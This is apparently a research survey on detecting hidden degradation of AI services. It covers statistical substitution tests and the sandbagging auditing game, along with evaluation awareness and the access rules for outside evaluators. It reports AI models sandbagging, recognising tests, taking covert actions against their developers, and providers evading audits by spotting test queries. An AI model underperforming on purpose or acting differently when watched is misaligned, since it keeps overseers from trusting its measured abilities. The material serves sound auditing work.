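4. For each prompt, the tester finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones:

r = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with the same score) / 100

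Here U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so the 100 values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. An altered model tends to give answers that the local copy finds too surprising or too predictable, and the values bunch up. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

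ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

where n is the number of prompts and r(i) is the i-th smallest value.

Zhu and colleagues report the statistical power of their test, averaged over every share of altered answers from none to all. Against 4-bit copies, the average was 0.39 for a Gemma model, 0.59 for a Mistral model and 0.64 for a Llama model. Model equality testing averaged 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63 with the same number of requests. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of the Gemma and Mistral models.

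Both tests were much better at detecting hidden system prompts that made a model ignore its safety rules. The rank-based test averaged between 0.86 and 0.90. But these prompts change a model's answers drastically, so an instruction to be slightly less thorough would probably be harder to detect.

To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the same model on a different type of chip. The rank-based test flagged it in 6% to 9% of trials and model equality testing in 8% to 14%, both somewhat above the intended 5%. One commercial service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character and led model equality testing to flag the service in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

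### Distributional fingerprint auditing

In October 2026, Miao and colleagues published a test that needs no local copy of the model, so it also works on closed models. It relies on models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number, a letter or a colour, a model gives some answers more often than others, and these preferences differ from model to model.

The tester asks five such questions, two in Chinese and three in English, 50 times each. For each question, a chi-squared test compares how often each option appears with how often it appeared in the reference sample:

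χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

This gives one p-value per question, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sources were the same. The method then combines the five p-values:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(1/2 − p)]

The tangent makes very small p-values count heavily, so one revealing question is enough to flag a service. For example, if four of five questions give p = 0.5, they contribute nothing to T. If the fifth gives p = 0.001, its tangent is about 318, so T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005.

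The researchers presented each of 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, as each of the others, which makes 240 combinations. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of the decisions were correct. This average includes only one honest case for every 15 substitutions, so the false-alarm rate could still be nearly 8%. The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Building the reference sample takes 5,000 requests and costs up to 96 cents, but testers can reuse it.

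This inexpensive test is somewhat fragile, because a change in settings can make an unchanged model fail. The researchers tried 26 changes to the settings. Under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the audits. DeepSeek Flash almost always failed when a prompt asked for direct answers, lowercase or a particular format.

The choice of prompts is a more basic problem. The main experiments with these three methods used Wikipedia passages, everyday chat and random choices. Such prompts can reveal a change to the weights, which tends to affect answers on every subject. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on programming examples and detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages. But if a classifier triggers the degradation only on certain subjects, answers on other subjects stay the same. A request for a random colour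 would have been very unlikely to trigger Fable 5's hidden safeguard for AI development, so the model would probably have passed such a test.

### How many tasks does a score comparison need?

Testers can also compare scores on tasks that matter to them. In the invented example from earlier, a developer weakens a model's answers on 30% of the tasks, and its score falls from 60% to 48%. The usual formula for the number of independent tasks needed to detect such a drop, with 80% power at the 5% level, is

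n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.48, n is about 267. The tester needs that many tasks for the suspect service and another 267 for the reference. Running a single task 267 times would only measure performance on that task.

A tester needs fewer tasks if both systems get the same ones, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If the weakening were the only thing that changed results, about 65 tasks would be enough. If chance also changed the result on 20% of tasks, half in each direction, the tester would need about 170.

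The required number grows quickly as the developer weakens a smaller share of the tasks. The table again assumes that weakening lowers the pass rate on those tasks from 60% to 20%.

| Share of tasks weakened | Observed score | Independent tasks needed for each system |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 267 |
| 10% | 56% | about 2,400 |
| 3% | 58.8% | about 26,000 |
| 1% | 59.6% | about 236,000 |

If the share of affected tasks falls to a tenth, the drop in the score also falls to a tenth. The tester then needs about a hundred times as many tasks, because the formula squares the drop. MMLU, the broad academic exam, has only about 14,000 questions, so a general benchmark of that size can't reliably reveal a restriction that affects 1% of its tasks. A tester who suspects that a particular subject is restricted needs far fewer tasks if they are all on that subject, because the share of affected tasks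 is then higher.

### Hitting a rare intervention and recognising it

Suppose a provider alters a random 1% of answers. The chance that n requests include at least one altered answer is

1 − 0.99^n

which reaches 95% at about 300 requests. But the tester then has 300 answers and doesn't know which one the provider altered, or whether it altered any. Models make mistakes anyway, so one poor answer proves nothing.

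*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes this in terms of "tells", answers that look unusual for the genuine model. The substitute produces tells more often than the genuine model, and the overall rate of tells is a weighted average of the two models' rates, as in the earlier mixture formula.

Suppose 1% of genuine answers and 50% of altered ones look unusual. If the provider alters 1% of answers, the overall rate of unusual answers rises from 1% to 1.49%, and the tester needs about 2,900 requests to detect the rise with 80% power. If the provider alters 30%, the rate rises to 15.7%, and about 20 requests are enough.

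The published experiments show the same decline. Zhang and colleagues asked models for random numbers and strings. When 30% of the answers were substituted, they detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of audits. These figures cover only pairs of models that had already proved easy enough for the method to tell apart. In Cai and colleagues' tests of larger models, where the substitute was an 8-bit copy, model equality testing did no better than chance when 20% of the answers were substituted.

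Estimating the share of degraded answers requires a different calculation. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, the typical error at a true share of 50% was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. The simulations drew answers from stored frequencies and assumed that the provider chose which requests to degrade at random. A safeguard that selects requests by subject would break that assumption.

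### Log-probabilities, timing and token counts

Some APIs return log-probabilities along with the text. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a token. Log-probabilities provide much more information than the text alone because they also show how likely other tokens were.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored services over time by sending the single letter "x", asking for one token back and recording the log-probabilities of the top candidates. These values vary slightly from request to request, so they averaged several requests and used random shuffles to test whether the averages had changed.

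One study compared log-probability tracking with model equality testing on five small open-weight models, each in 58 altered versions, some with very slight changes. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separating altered models from originals and 0.5 means guessing, log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and model equality testing scored 0.670. Hourly monitoring for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with model equality testing.

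These results are less encouraging for a case like Fable 5. Every method had trouble with low-rank adapters, which Anthropic may have used for its hidden safeguard. The letter "x" also wouldn't trigger a safeguard that depends on the prompt's subject. Many services don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could get them from only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic returned none.

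*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to monitor services that return only text. The method uses the first token of each answer, which keeps the cost low. It is meant to detect changes such as fine-tuning, compression or a new system prompt.

Response times can also be a clue. A smaller model usually writes faster, and Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies models by the time between tokens. But speed also depends on the hardware, the network and how busy the servers are. Steering needs so little extra computation that it would probably have almost no effect on timing.

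Token counts could reveal a hidden prompt, which lengthens the input, or a cut in reasoning, which shortens the output. But the tester has to trust the provider's figures. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) leaves such data out of its audit because a relay can forge them. A developer also controls the counts it reports.

### The missing reference sample

For an open-weight model, a tester can download the weights and produce a reference sample. This isn't possible for closed models such as Claude or GPT, because the developer is the only source of genuine answers.

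A tester who suspects a reseller can compare its answers with those from the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* did this using model equality testing and found that one reseller's GPT-5 answers differed measurably from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test wouldn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

If the tester suspects the developer of degrading the model, the official API can't serve as an independent reference. For example, if the developer weakened every answer about distributed training, the tester's reference sample on that subject would be as weak as the answers under test. The two sets would match no matter how many requests the tester sent.

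Gao and colleagues suggest detecting changes over time by comparing an API's current answers with its earlier ones. This works only if the developer weakened the model after the tester began collecting answers. Fable 5's hidden safeguard was in place from release, so even a tester who started on the first day would have had no clean sample.

A time gap between the reference answers and the audited answers can also cause false alarms. When Tian used references that were two to four days newer than the answers he was auditing, his test wrongly flagged 3 of 24 honest sessions with Claude Sonnet. Using references collected at the same time as the audited answers brought the false-alarm rate back to normal.

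A reference sample is even harder to get for long tasks, because a model answers differently deep in a conversation than at the start. Tian found that when the reference sample came from fresh conversations, model equality testing wrongly flagged each of the nine models he tried in 55% to 100% of repetitions.

A tester can also miss a substitution when a second model takes over partway through a conversation, because the second model picks up the style of the first. A text classifier recognised the smaller Claude Haiku posing as Sonnet in 87% of Haiku's own conversations, but in only 54% of those that Sonnet had begun and Haiku continued. A hidden fallback late in a long task could be hard to recognise for the same reason.

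Tian sends the same conversation history to the official API four times and ranks the suspect answer among the four replies. In his tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, this method flagged 81% of sessions with a substitute and 5.6% of sessions without one after four turns. The reference answers for one Sonnet audit cost about $0.45. The method solves the problem of conversation history, but it still relies on the official API being genuine.

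### What a tester can do without a reference

A tester who has no genuine answers on the restricted subject for comparison can still look for patterns that a restriction would probably cause. For example, the tester can write pairs of tasks that need the same skills but differ in subject, such as fixing the same kind of synchronisation bug in software for training a language model and in software for simulating the weather. A large gap in performance between the two subjects would be suspicious.

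The gap might also arise because the sensitive tasks are harder. The tester can check this by giving the pairs to another model that has no such restriction. Suppose the new model passes 60% of the neutral tasks and 48% of the sensitive ones, while an older, unrestricted model passes 50% of each. The two sets of tasks then seem about equally hard, and the new model's gap of 12 percentage points remains unexplained.

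Comparing four scores is noisier than comparing two, so this test needs about 540 independent tasks in each of the four groups. Pairing reduces the number, as before. But writing hundreds of realistic AI-development tasks with neutral twins would be a lot of work, especially if each one takes an agent hours to complete. Even a clear gap could reflect a real weakness in the subject rather than degradation.

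Repeating the same task may not help a tester detect degradation. In the earlier example, a model passed 90% of its normal runs and 20% of its randomly weakened ones, for an overall pass rate of 69%. If each run is independent, its passes and failures look the same as those of an unrestricted model that passes 69% of the time, however often the tester repeats the task.

Repeating the test helps if the restriction comes in stretches, as Anthropic's "sticky" misrouting did in 2025. In batches of 20 runs, most results would fall within about 20 points of 69% by chance alone. If some batches came out near 90% and others near 20%, something other than chance would have to differ between them, though it might still be an ordinary fault.

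A tester can also send the same tasks from several accounts at the same time. If the settings and service tier are the same, a consistent difference in the answers would suggest that the provider treats the accounts differently. This could reveal a restriction aimed at particular customers, but not one that applies to everyone.

Comparing cloud providers that sell the same model has a similar limit. If the developer's safeguard runs on every cloud, the answers will be equally weak everywhere. If it runs on only some, the comparison could reveal it, but clouds also differ for unrelated reasons. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of providers offering the same model, found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs, and attributed them to compression and low-level software. A gap that appears only on the sensitive half of matched tasks would therefore be much better evidence of degradation than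 a general difference between two clouds.

All these methods assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts and Tian uses ordinary conversation turns, partly to make their audits harder to spot. A provider that can recognise test queries can defeat the methods by answering those queries without degradation. This is one reason Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware more robust than any test of the answers.

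## Can a tester tell a restricted model from one that cannot do the task or is holding back?

Suppose a new model passes only 20% of a set of tasks that involve building software to train other models. It may be unable to do the rest, or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The developer may also have restricted the served system, for example by adding a hidden prompt or switching to another model. A statistical comparison of answers can at best show that a service has changed. To find out why the score is low, a tester has to change the conditions and see how the score changes.

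### What each explanation predicts

| Check | The model lacks the ability | The model is sandbagging | The developer restricted the served system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Small gains | Gains if the prompt removes the reason for holding back | Small gains while the restriction is active |
| Training on a few correct solutions | Small gains | A large jump | A separate copy of the weights does well even before training |
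| A helpful-only version | No gain | A gain if the model was trying to avoid harm | A gain only if the developer also lifts the restriction |
| Internal activations | No signs of deception | Possible signs of deception | Traces of steering, or another model's activations |

Better prompts often help models that aren't holding back too, so a modest gain is weak evidence for any of the three explanations. Training on a few examples can reveal more, because so few examples can't teach a model much. A large improvement after such training suggests that the model already had the ability.

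If the restriction acts at inference time, it would not affect a copy of the weights run on the tester's own computers. But if the tester trained the model through the developer's service, the restriction could still apply to the trained version. The score might then barely change, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the model cannot do the task.

A limit trained into the weights, like the one Anthropic reportedly gave Fable 5.2, is harder to classify. If the training only suppressed the ability, a few examples might bring it back, as with sandbagging. If the training removed the ability, the model can't do the tasks, and a tester could not tell from the score alone that the developer had intended this.

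### The auditing game

Researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested several of these checks in a game between two teams (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared the models, and a blue team tried to find the ones that were underperforming. Each team had three or four people.

The red team trained its sandbagging models to do worse unless the input contained a particular trigger. Each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the trigger on at least one test, to show that the ability was still there. The benign models had to stay within 5 points of the models they came from. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to mislead the blue team.

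In a trial game with five simple models, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three benign ones. The final game had five harder models. The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours examining the models without training them, and then had another 80 in which it could train them. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

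| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with a habit of using double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with a habit of switching languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

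To classify a model correctly, the blue team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to a sandbagging model and at most 50% to a benign one. It classified one model correctly without training and two with training, while coin flips would get 2.5 right on average. The researchers think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because of these rules.

Even the blue team's correct verdict that Oak was sandbagging was partly luck. The team gave only a 75% probability that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking exercises, where it actually was. It was most confident of sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems, but Oak wasn't holding back on those.

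In the first phase, the blue team relied mostly on black-box methods. It read transcripts by hand and with AI tools, looking for implausible mistakes. It found nothing suspicious in Cedar and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". However, it found many reasons to suspect the benign models. One AI tool treated Baobab's score of 49.9% on GPQA Diamond as a sign that the model was aiming for a middling result. Yew looked suspicious because the team expected such a large model to do better.

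The blue team also tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, which shouldn't help a benign model. Some of the unrelated prompts raised benign models' scores anyway, and Yew typically gained more from prompting than Cedar did.

White-box methods, which look inside the model, worked somewhat better. The team trained probes to recognise the activations that appear when a model plays a dishonest character. These probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered high scores, and the probe for Oak failed the team's own checks. The blue team saw Cedar's high scores but didn't trust them enough to act on them.

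Training was the most successful method. The blue team trained a model on a single correct solution and then measured its score on the same kind of task. This brought out Cedar's full ability. The team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking exercises, but the researchers later found that training on one example raised Oak's score there by about 35 points. Oak's trigger raised it by only 13 points, so the size of an increase is a poor measure of how much ability was hidden.

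Benign models sometimes improved as well. One example raised the GPQA Diamond score of Baobab, a benign model, by 10 points, and the blue team still believed that it was sandbagging. Almost every model learned to play noughts and crosses nearly perfectly from one example, because the opponent always made the same moves.

Training on one kind of task and testing on another exposed Cedar's underperformance but not Oak's, which was too narrow. The team also trained models to stop refusing harmful requests, the closest the study came to a helpful-only version. This uncovered no hidden ability and lowered most scores.

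After the game, the researchers added random noise to the weights to see whether this would disrupt whatever was holding the models back. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of about 9% of their original value on tasks where the models were sandbagging, and by 4% on the others. The difference was too small and inconsistent to detect sandbagging reliably.

False alarms are a bigger problem when few models have hidden capabilities. Suppose 10 of 100 models do, and a test flags 90% of those but also 20% of the rest. It would correctly flag 9 models and wrongly flag 18, so only a third of its flags would be correct.

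### Built into the weights or added later

Taylor and colleagues call their models sandbagging, but people had trained the models to underperform, which the researchers compare to a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. The game is therefore fairly direct evidence about degradation that a developer builds into the weights. A tester who only reads the answers can miss this degradation completely. A tester who can train the weights has a good chance of recovering the ability, but may need a correct solution to the kind of task that the developer restricted.

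The evidence covers only ten models and one blue team, and both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same Llama model. The researchers also warn that models with a trigger may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for their own reasons.

A safety evaluator may not need to know why a model underperformed, as long as training brings out what the model can do. The researchers recommend that developers use this kind of training before they measure dangerous capabilities. The training is harder to apply to open-ended work such as AI research, because there may be no reference answer to train on.

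The game can't show whether any of these methods would expose a restriction added at inference time. The blue team had the weights and could read and change every system prompt, with no hidden classifier or router between it and the model. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so a team with a copy of the weights in June would have found a fully capable model, however much Anthropic restricted the product. A team using the public interface could only have prompted the model and read transcripts, the methods that failed in the game.

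A hidden switch to a weaker model would probably be at least as hard to spot in transcripts as Cedar was, because the answers would come from an actual weaker model, whereas Cedar had only learned to imitate one.

### Anthropic's check on Mythos 5

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic checked its own dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging. It used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to score 2,440 transcripts, of which 1,700 came from biology tests on a helpful-only version, 500 from cybersecurity tasks and 240 from tests of AI research and development. Each transcript received a score from 0 to 10 for refusals, deliberate errors, low helpfulness or any sign that the tested model had considered them, and a separate score for anything else unusual or concerning.

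Only nine cases were above a low threshold, and a researcher reviewed them all. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but then made a serious attempt. In two, it reasoned that it shouldn't try too hard at one harmful part of a biology task. In the last, it decided against a trick that would have unfairly improved its result.

Anthropic concluded that the final Mythos 5 showed no concerning sandbagging. It discounted the helpful-only model's hesitation partly because that model usually pointed out weaknesses in its own work and because several of the most important tests used tasks that weren't harmful in themselves. Anthropic also ran about 1,450 simulated investigations of the helpful-only model and found few changes in its safety-related behaviour.

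This is reasonable evidence against crude or openly reasoned sandbagging. It is weaker evidence against the kind Cedar showed, because Anthropic was mainly reading transcripts, and the blue team had found nothing in Cedar's. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't hide sandbagging that reliably unless someone trained them to. But AISI, which had access to Mythos 5's full reasoning, concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models.

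Anthropic calls the check "lightweight" and says that none of the tests it covered was critical to the company's formal risk decisions. The check wasn't designed to find restrictions on the public product, since the transcripts came from versions of Mythos 5, not Fable 5.

### Evaluation awareness

To underperform only on tests, a model has to recognise when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model in which the speaker's team saw this happen spontaneously, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. OpenAI has since found that some training meant to improve capabilities made models reason more about grading and oversight, including during capability tests.

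Counting such remarks misses any awareness that a model doesn't put into words, so Anthropic measured Mythos 5's awareness in three other ways. Two used the model's activations, and the third asked the model how realistic the situation seemed. All three could distinguish tests from real use, but their results agreed only weakly on which tests the model had recognised. Anthropic thinks the measures may capture different kinds of awareness or may be noisy.

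In 200 test scenarios, Anthropic also used steering to suppress three internal patterns linked to awareness of being tested. Suppressing one made Mythos 5 mention tests less often and misbehave more, while suppressing the other two had smaller, less consistent effects. The scenarios tested behaviour rather than ability, so they don't show that awareness lowers capability scores.

Anthropic returned to the subject in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model might then underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Kumari writes that, according to the report, people could also instruct a model to underperform on dangerous-capability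 tests. If a developer did this with a hidden prompt, the model would be holding back because the developer had restricted the served system, so both the restriction and the holding back would explain the result.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to low because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

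thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes the report's claim that evaluation awareness only partly undermines Anthropic's alignment assessments. He agrees that the company would probably catch conscious sandbagging over time, but not underperformance caused by a lack of motivation, which he thinks already happens to some extent. This would be especially hard to distinguish from inability, since the model might have no plan for anyone to find.

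Other outside reviewers have similar doubts about earlier models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed with the company mainly about how much its alignment assessment could detect. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers it plausible that Mythos Preview often recognised the relevant capability tests and that Anthropic did not bring out the model's full ability.

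More realistic tests could help testers distinguish evaluation awareness from a restriction. If a model underperforms because it recognises a test, its score should rise when the test looks more like ordinary work. If a classifier restricts the model based on subject matter, it would flag the realistic version too, and the score would stay low. But the score could also stay low because the model lacks the ability or still recognises the test.

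### Checks that need the developer

A developer can run the same tasks with its classifiers, steering and routing switched off to test directly whether a restriction caused a low score. It can also train the model on correct solutions, make a helpful-only version and examine the activations. A tester using the public interface can't do any of this and may not see the model's full reasoning. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning.

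Developers also have records of how customers and staff use their models. Anthropic pairs transcripts of its tests with transcripts of real use to measure how realistic the tests are. An outside tester can write realistic tasks but usually has no such records to compare them with.

Some outside evaluators get part of this access by agreement, but it doesn't always settle the question. AISI had access to a pre-release version of Mythos 5 and its full reasoning, and used impossible tasks to study whether the model would cheat or deceive. In a statement in Anthropic's card, AISI says it couldn't be confident about what the results meant, because it had too little time and the model might have recognised the tests.

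## What access do evaluators get, and what do agreements and laws guarantee?

Outside evaluators get access beyond the public interface only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. So far, developers have mostly granted this access voluntarily, on terms that have varied by evaluator and model.

### What METR, AISI and SecureBio received

AISI and METR both tested Claude Mythos 5 rather than Fable 5, so Fable 5's extra classifiers did not interfere with their results. AISI also got the model's full reasoning. Both organisations wanted more time.

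METR had access to both the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the "railfree" version. A tester with both can run the same tasks on each to measure how much the guardrails lower the score. In return, METR agreed that OpenAI could block some of METR's conclusions.

SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. SecureBio's *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* lets a developer see the report in advance and point out confidential business information for removal, but doesn't let it remove results because they are unfavourable. As written, these terms protect the evaluator better than METR's terms for the same model. A dispute is still possible, because the details of a hidden safeguard could be both a trade secret and the reason for a low score.

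Government institutes have had the most detailed access to safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safeguard classifiers, along with design details, known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. The access was meant to help testers find ways around the safeguards, but a tester with those scores could also see which requests a classifier had flagged.

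Sometimes an evaluator gets only a developer's assurance about its internal results. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI told METR that the findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is useful because a developer that knew its model had performed much better in internal tests would have to lie or stay silent. But the evaluator can't check the assurance without seeing those results.

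*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out the evaluators' level and type of access to the model, as well as their conflicts of interest. Without the access details, readers can't judge whether a safeguard might have affected the score.

### What the public interface leaves out

Most academics and benchmark operators have no such agreements. Kapoor's group at Princeton, for example, could choose its tasks, scaffold and budget, but Anthropic decided which Fable 5 requests its classifiers would flag.

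Evaluators can respond by attributing a public score to the particular serving route they tested, rather than to the model. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, does this and publishes no ranking of models apart from their serving routes, because an evaluator of a closed model never controls the whole serving configuration.

Before a route can enter the test, it must meet technical requirements, such as accepting 13 images in one request without altering them and working with a catalogue of 25 tools. These checks can catch a provider that shrinks images or drops tools, but a route that quietly weakened its answers on one subject could still pass them all.

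### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says external evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues therefore proposed three access levels in January 2026. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to test it. The last column of the table applies the levels to a hidden restriction like Fable 5's.

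| Level | Access to the model | Information about deployment | What it could reveal about a hidden restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests, read the raw reasoning, use a helpful-only version, switch classifiers on and off | System prompt, list of safeguards, design of the filters | That the restriction exists, if the list is complete |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model, see log-probabilities and classifier responses | Also settings used when the model answers | Which test requests the classifier flagged |
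| AL3 | Also read and change activations, test the classifiers directly | Also filter thresholds and full internal test reports | How the classifier treats other requests, and possible traces of steering |

Evaluators get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for clear jumps in capability, and AL3 for release decisions that depend on the results. Developers can also mix levels, for instance by giving deep access to the model but little information about its training.

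Deep access to the model can't fully replace information about deployment. An evaluator with the weights but no list of safeguards might never learn that the public product has a classifier for AI development. Black-box access would be more useful here if it came with a complete list of safeguards and a switch to turn them off, because the evaluator could then run the same tasks with the safeguards on and off and calculate their effect on the score.

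In early 2026, evaluators' access fell short of even the lowest level in some respects. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often had days rather than weeks, and that no frontier company appeared to have given them more than 20 business days. They also described the information evaluators receive as limited and often unverifiable. This seriously weakens evaluators' ability to detect covert degradation, because a developer that hides a restriction from its users could also omit it from the information it gives evaluators.

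### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

White-box access lets an evaluator see and change what happens inside a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had tried it on a closed model by January. In May, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argued that evaluators now need it because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

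A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal that it is aware of being evaluated. Anthropic used probes on Claude Mythos Preview's activations and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%. The model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%, so an evaluator who could read only the text would have missed most of it.

Apollo Research also offers evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Working with OpenAI, it edited the reasoning of the company's o3 model and measured how often the model took covert actions, in which it secretly acts against what its developers or users want. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary users can't edit a model's reasoning, so an outside tester could not have run this experiment through the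 public interface.

The experiment is good evidence that awareness affected o3's behaviour. It doesn't show that awareness lowers scores on capability tests, which would be a closer parallel to covert degradation. Apollo Research also tests models for developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to get at least the model's raw reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it. If a developer uses steering to make a model less aware of being tested, Apollo thinks external evaluators should be able to do the same. Its broadest proposal, parity, would give outside evaluators the same kinds of access that the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

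Parity with internal testers' access would also help with hidden restrictions. If Anthropic's staff could test AI-development tasks with the safeguard on and off, outside evaluators could too. But if staff tested only an unrestricted copy, outside evaluators would get only that copy and wouldn't learn how the safeguard affects the product.

White-box access to a separate copy has the same limit. To find steering in the public product, an evaluator would need activations recorded on the servers that handle customers' requests, while those servers answered the test questions.

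### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful about who gets this access, and Charnock and colleagues describe several. Someone could use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and very deep access might let an attacker reconstruct parts of the weights. Leaked notes on how to bypass a classifier would help criminals. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, and an evaluator that works for several companies might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

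Outside assessments also take staff time. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of the large developers, accepts that they can build confidence in safety claims and bring in expertise, but treats them as a supplement to internal testing, for use "where appropriate". That wording lets the developer decide when an assessment is appropriate.

Most of the security problems have partial solutions. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators examine the model through a special interface. Companies can give each evaluator a temporary account, limit it to the necessary information and record what the evaluator does. For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work on site. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. Apollo Research suggests isolated test environments but leaves the technical details open.

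To detect covert degradation, an evaluator mainly needs to know whether the system restricted a given test request, which is less sensitive information than the model's weights. Anthropic's argument for hiding the June safeguard was that people can probe a visible one for weak points. That argument supports withholding classifier scores from the public, but it is much weaker when applied to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement and whose requests the company can log.

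### What the evaluators' own standards require

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms so that each doesn't have to negotiate alone. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, published in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations, and the speakers at its launch included staff of METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*.

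According to the summary of AEF-1 in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators need at least open-ended access to send requests to the model, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power and time to explore, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and the presentation of its results.

Charnock and colleagues quote AEF-1's requirement for the version tested, which is enough access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The right version therefore depends on the claim. An evaluator needs a version without safeguards to assess what the model could do without them, and a version with safeguards to assess how well they work.

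Under its own rules, SecureBio tests pre-release versions that are as close as possible to the planned product, including its tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. In its reports, it states which configurations it had and for how long, and says so if the access was inadequate.

If a developer followed these rules honestly, a restriction like Fable 5's would probably be discovered, because the version SecureBio received would include it among the safeguards. But "as close as possible" allows some differences, and SecureBio tests before release, so a developer could add a restriction the following week. Charnock and colleagues similarly note that during a long evaluation, the model may change so much in 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

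AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, wants audits to cover whole companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines such an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It says auditors should examine the company's internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety, as well as its public products.

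*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI. The Decoder describes this level as roughly the current situation, with limited testing and restricted access.

A company-wide audit could find a hidden restriction without testing any answers, for example in a design document or server settings. That is an advantage over the statistical methods, which need a genuine reference sample. But an AAL-1 audit would miss a restriction that the company introduced after the auditors left, and it might miss one that the company was determined to conceal. The higher levels address both problems but require much more access and staff.

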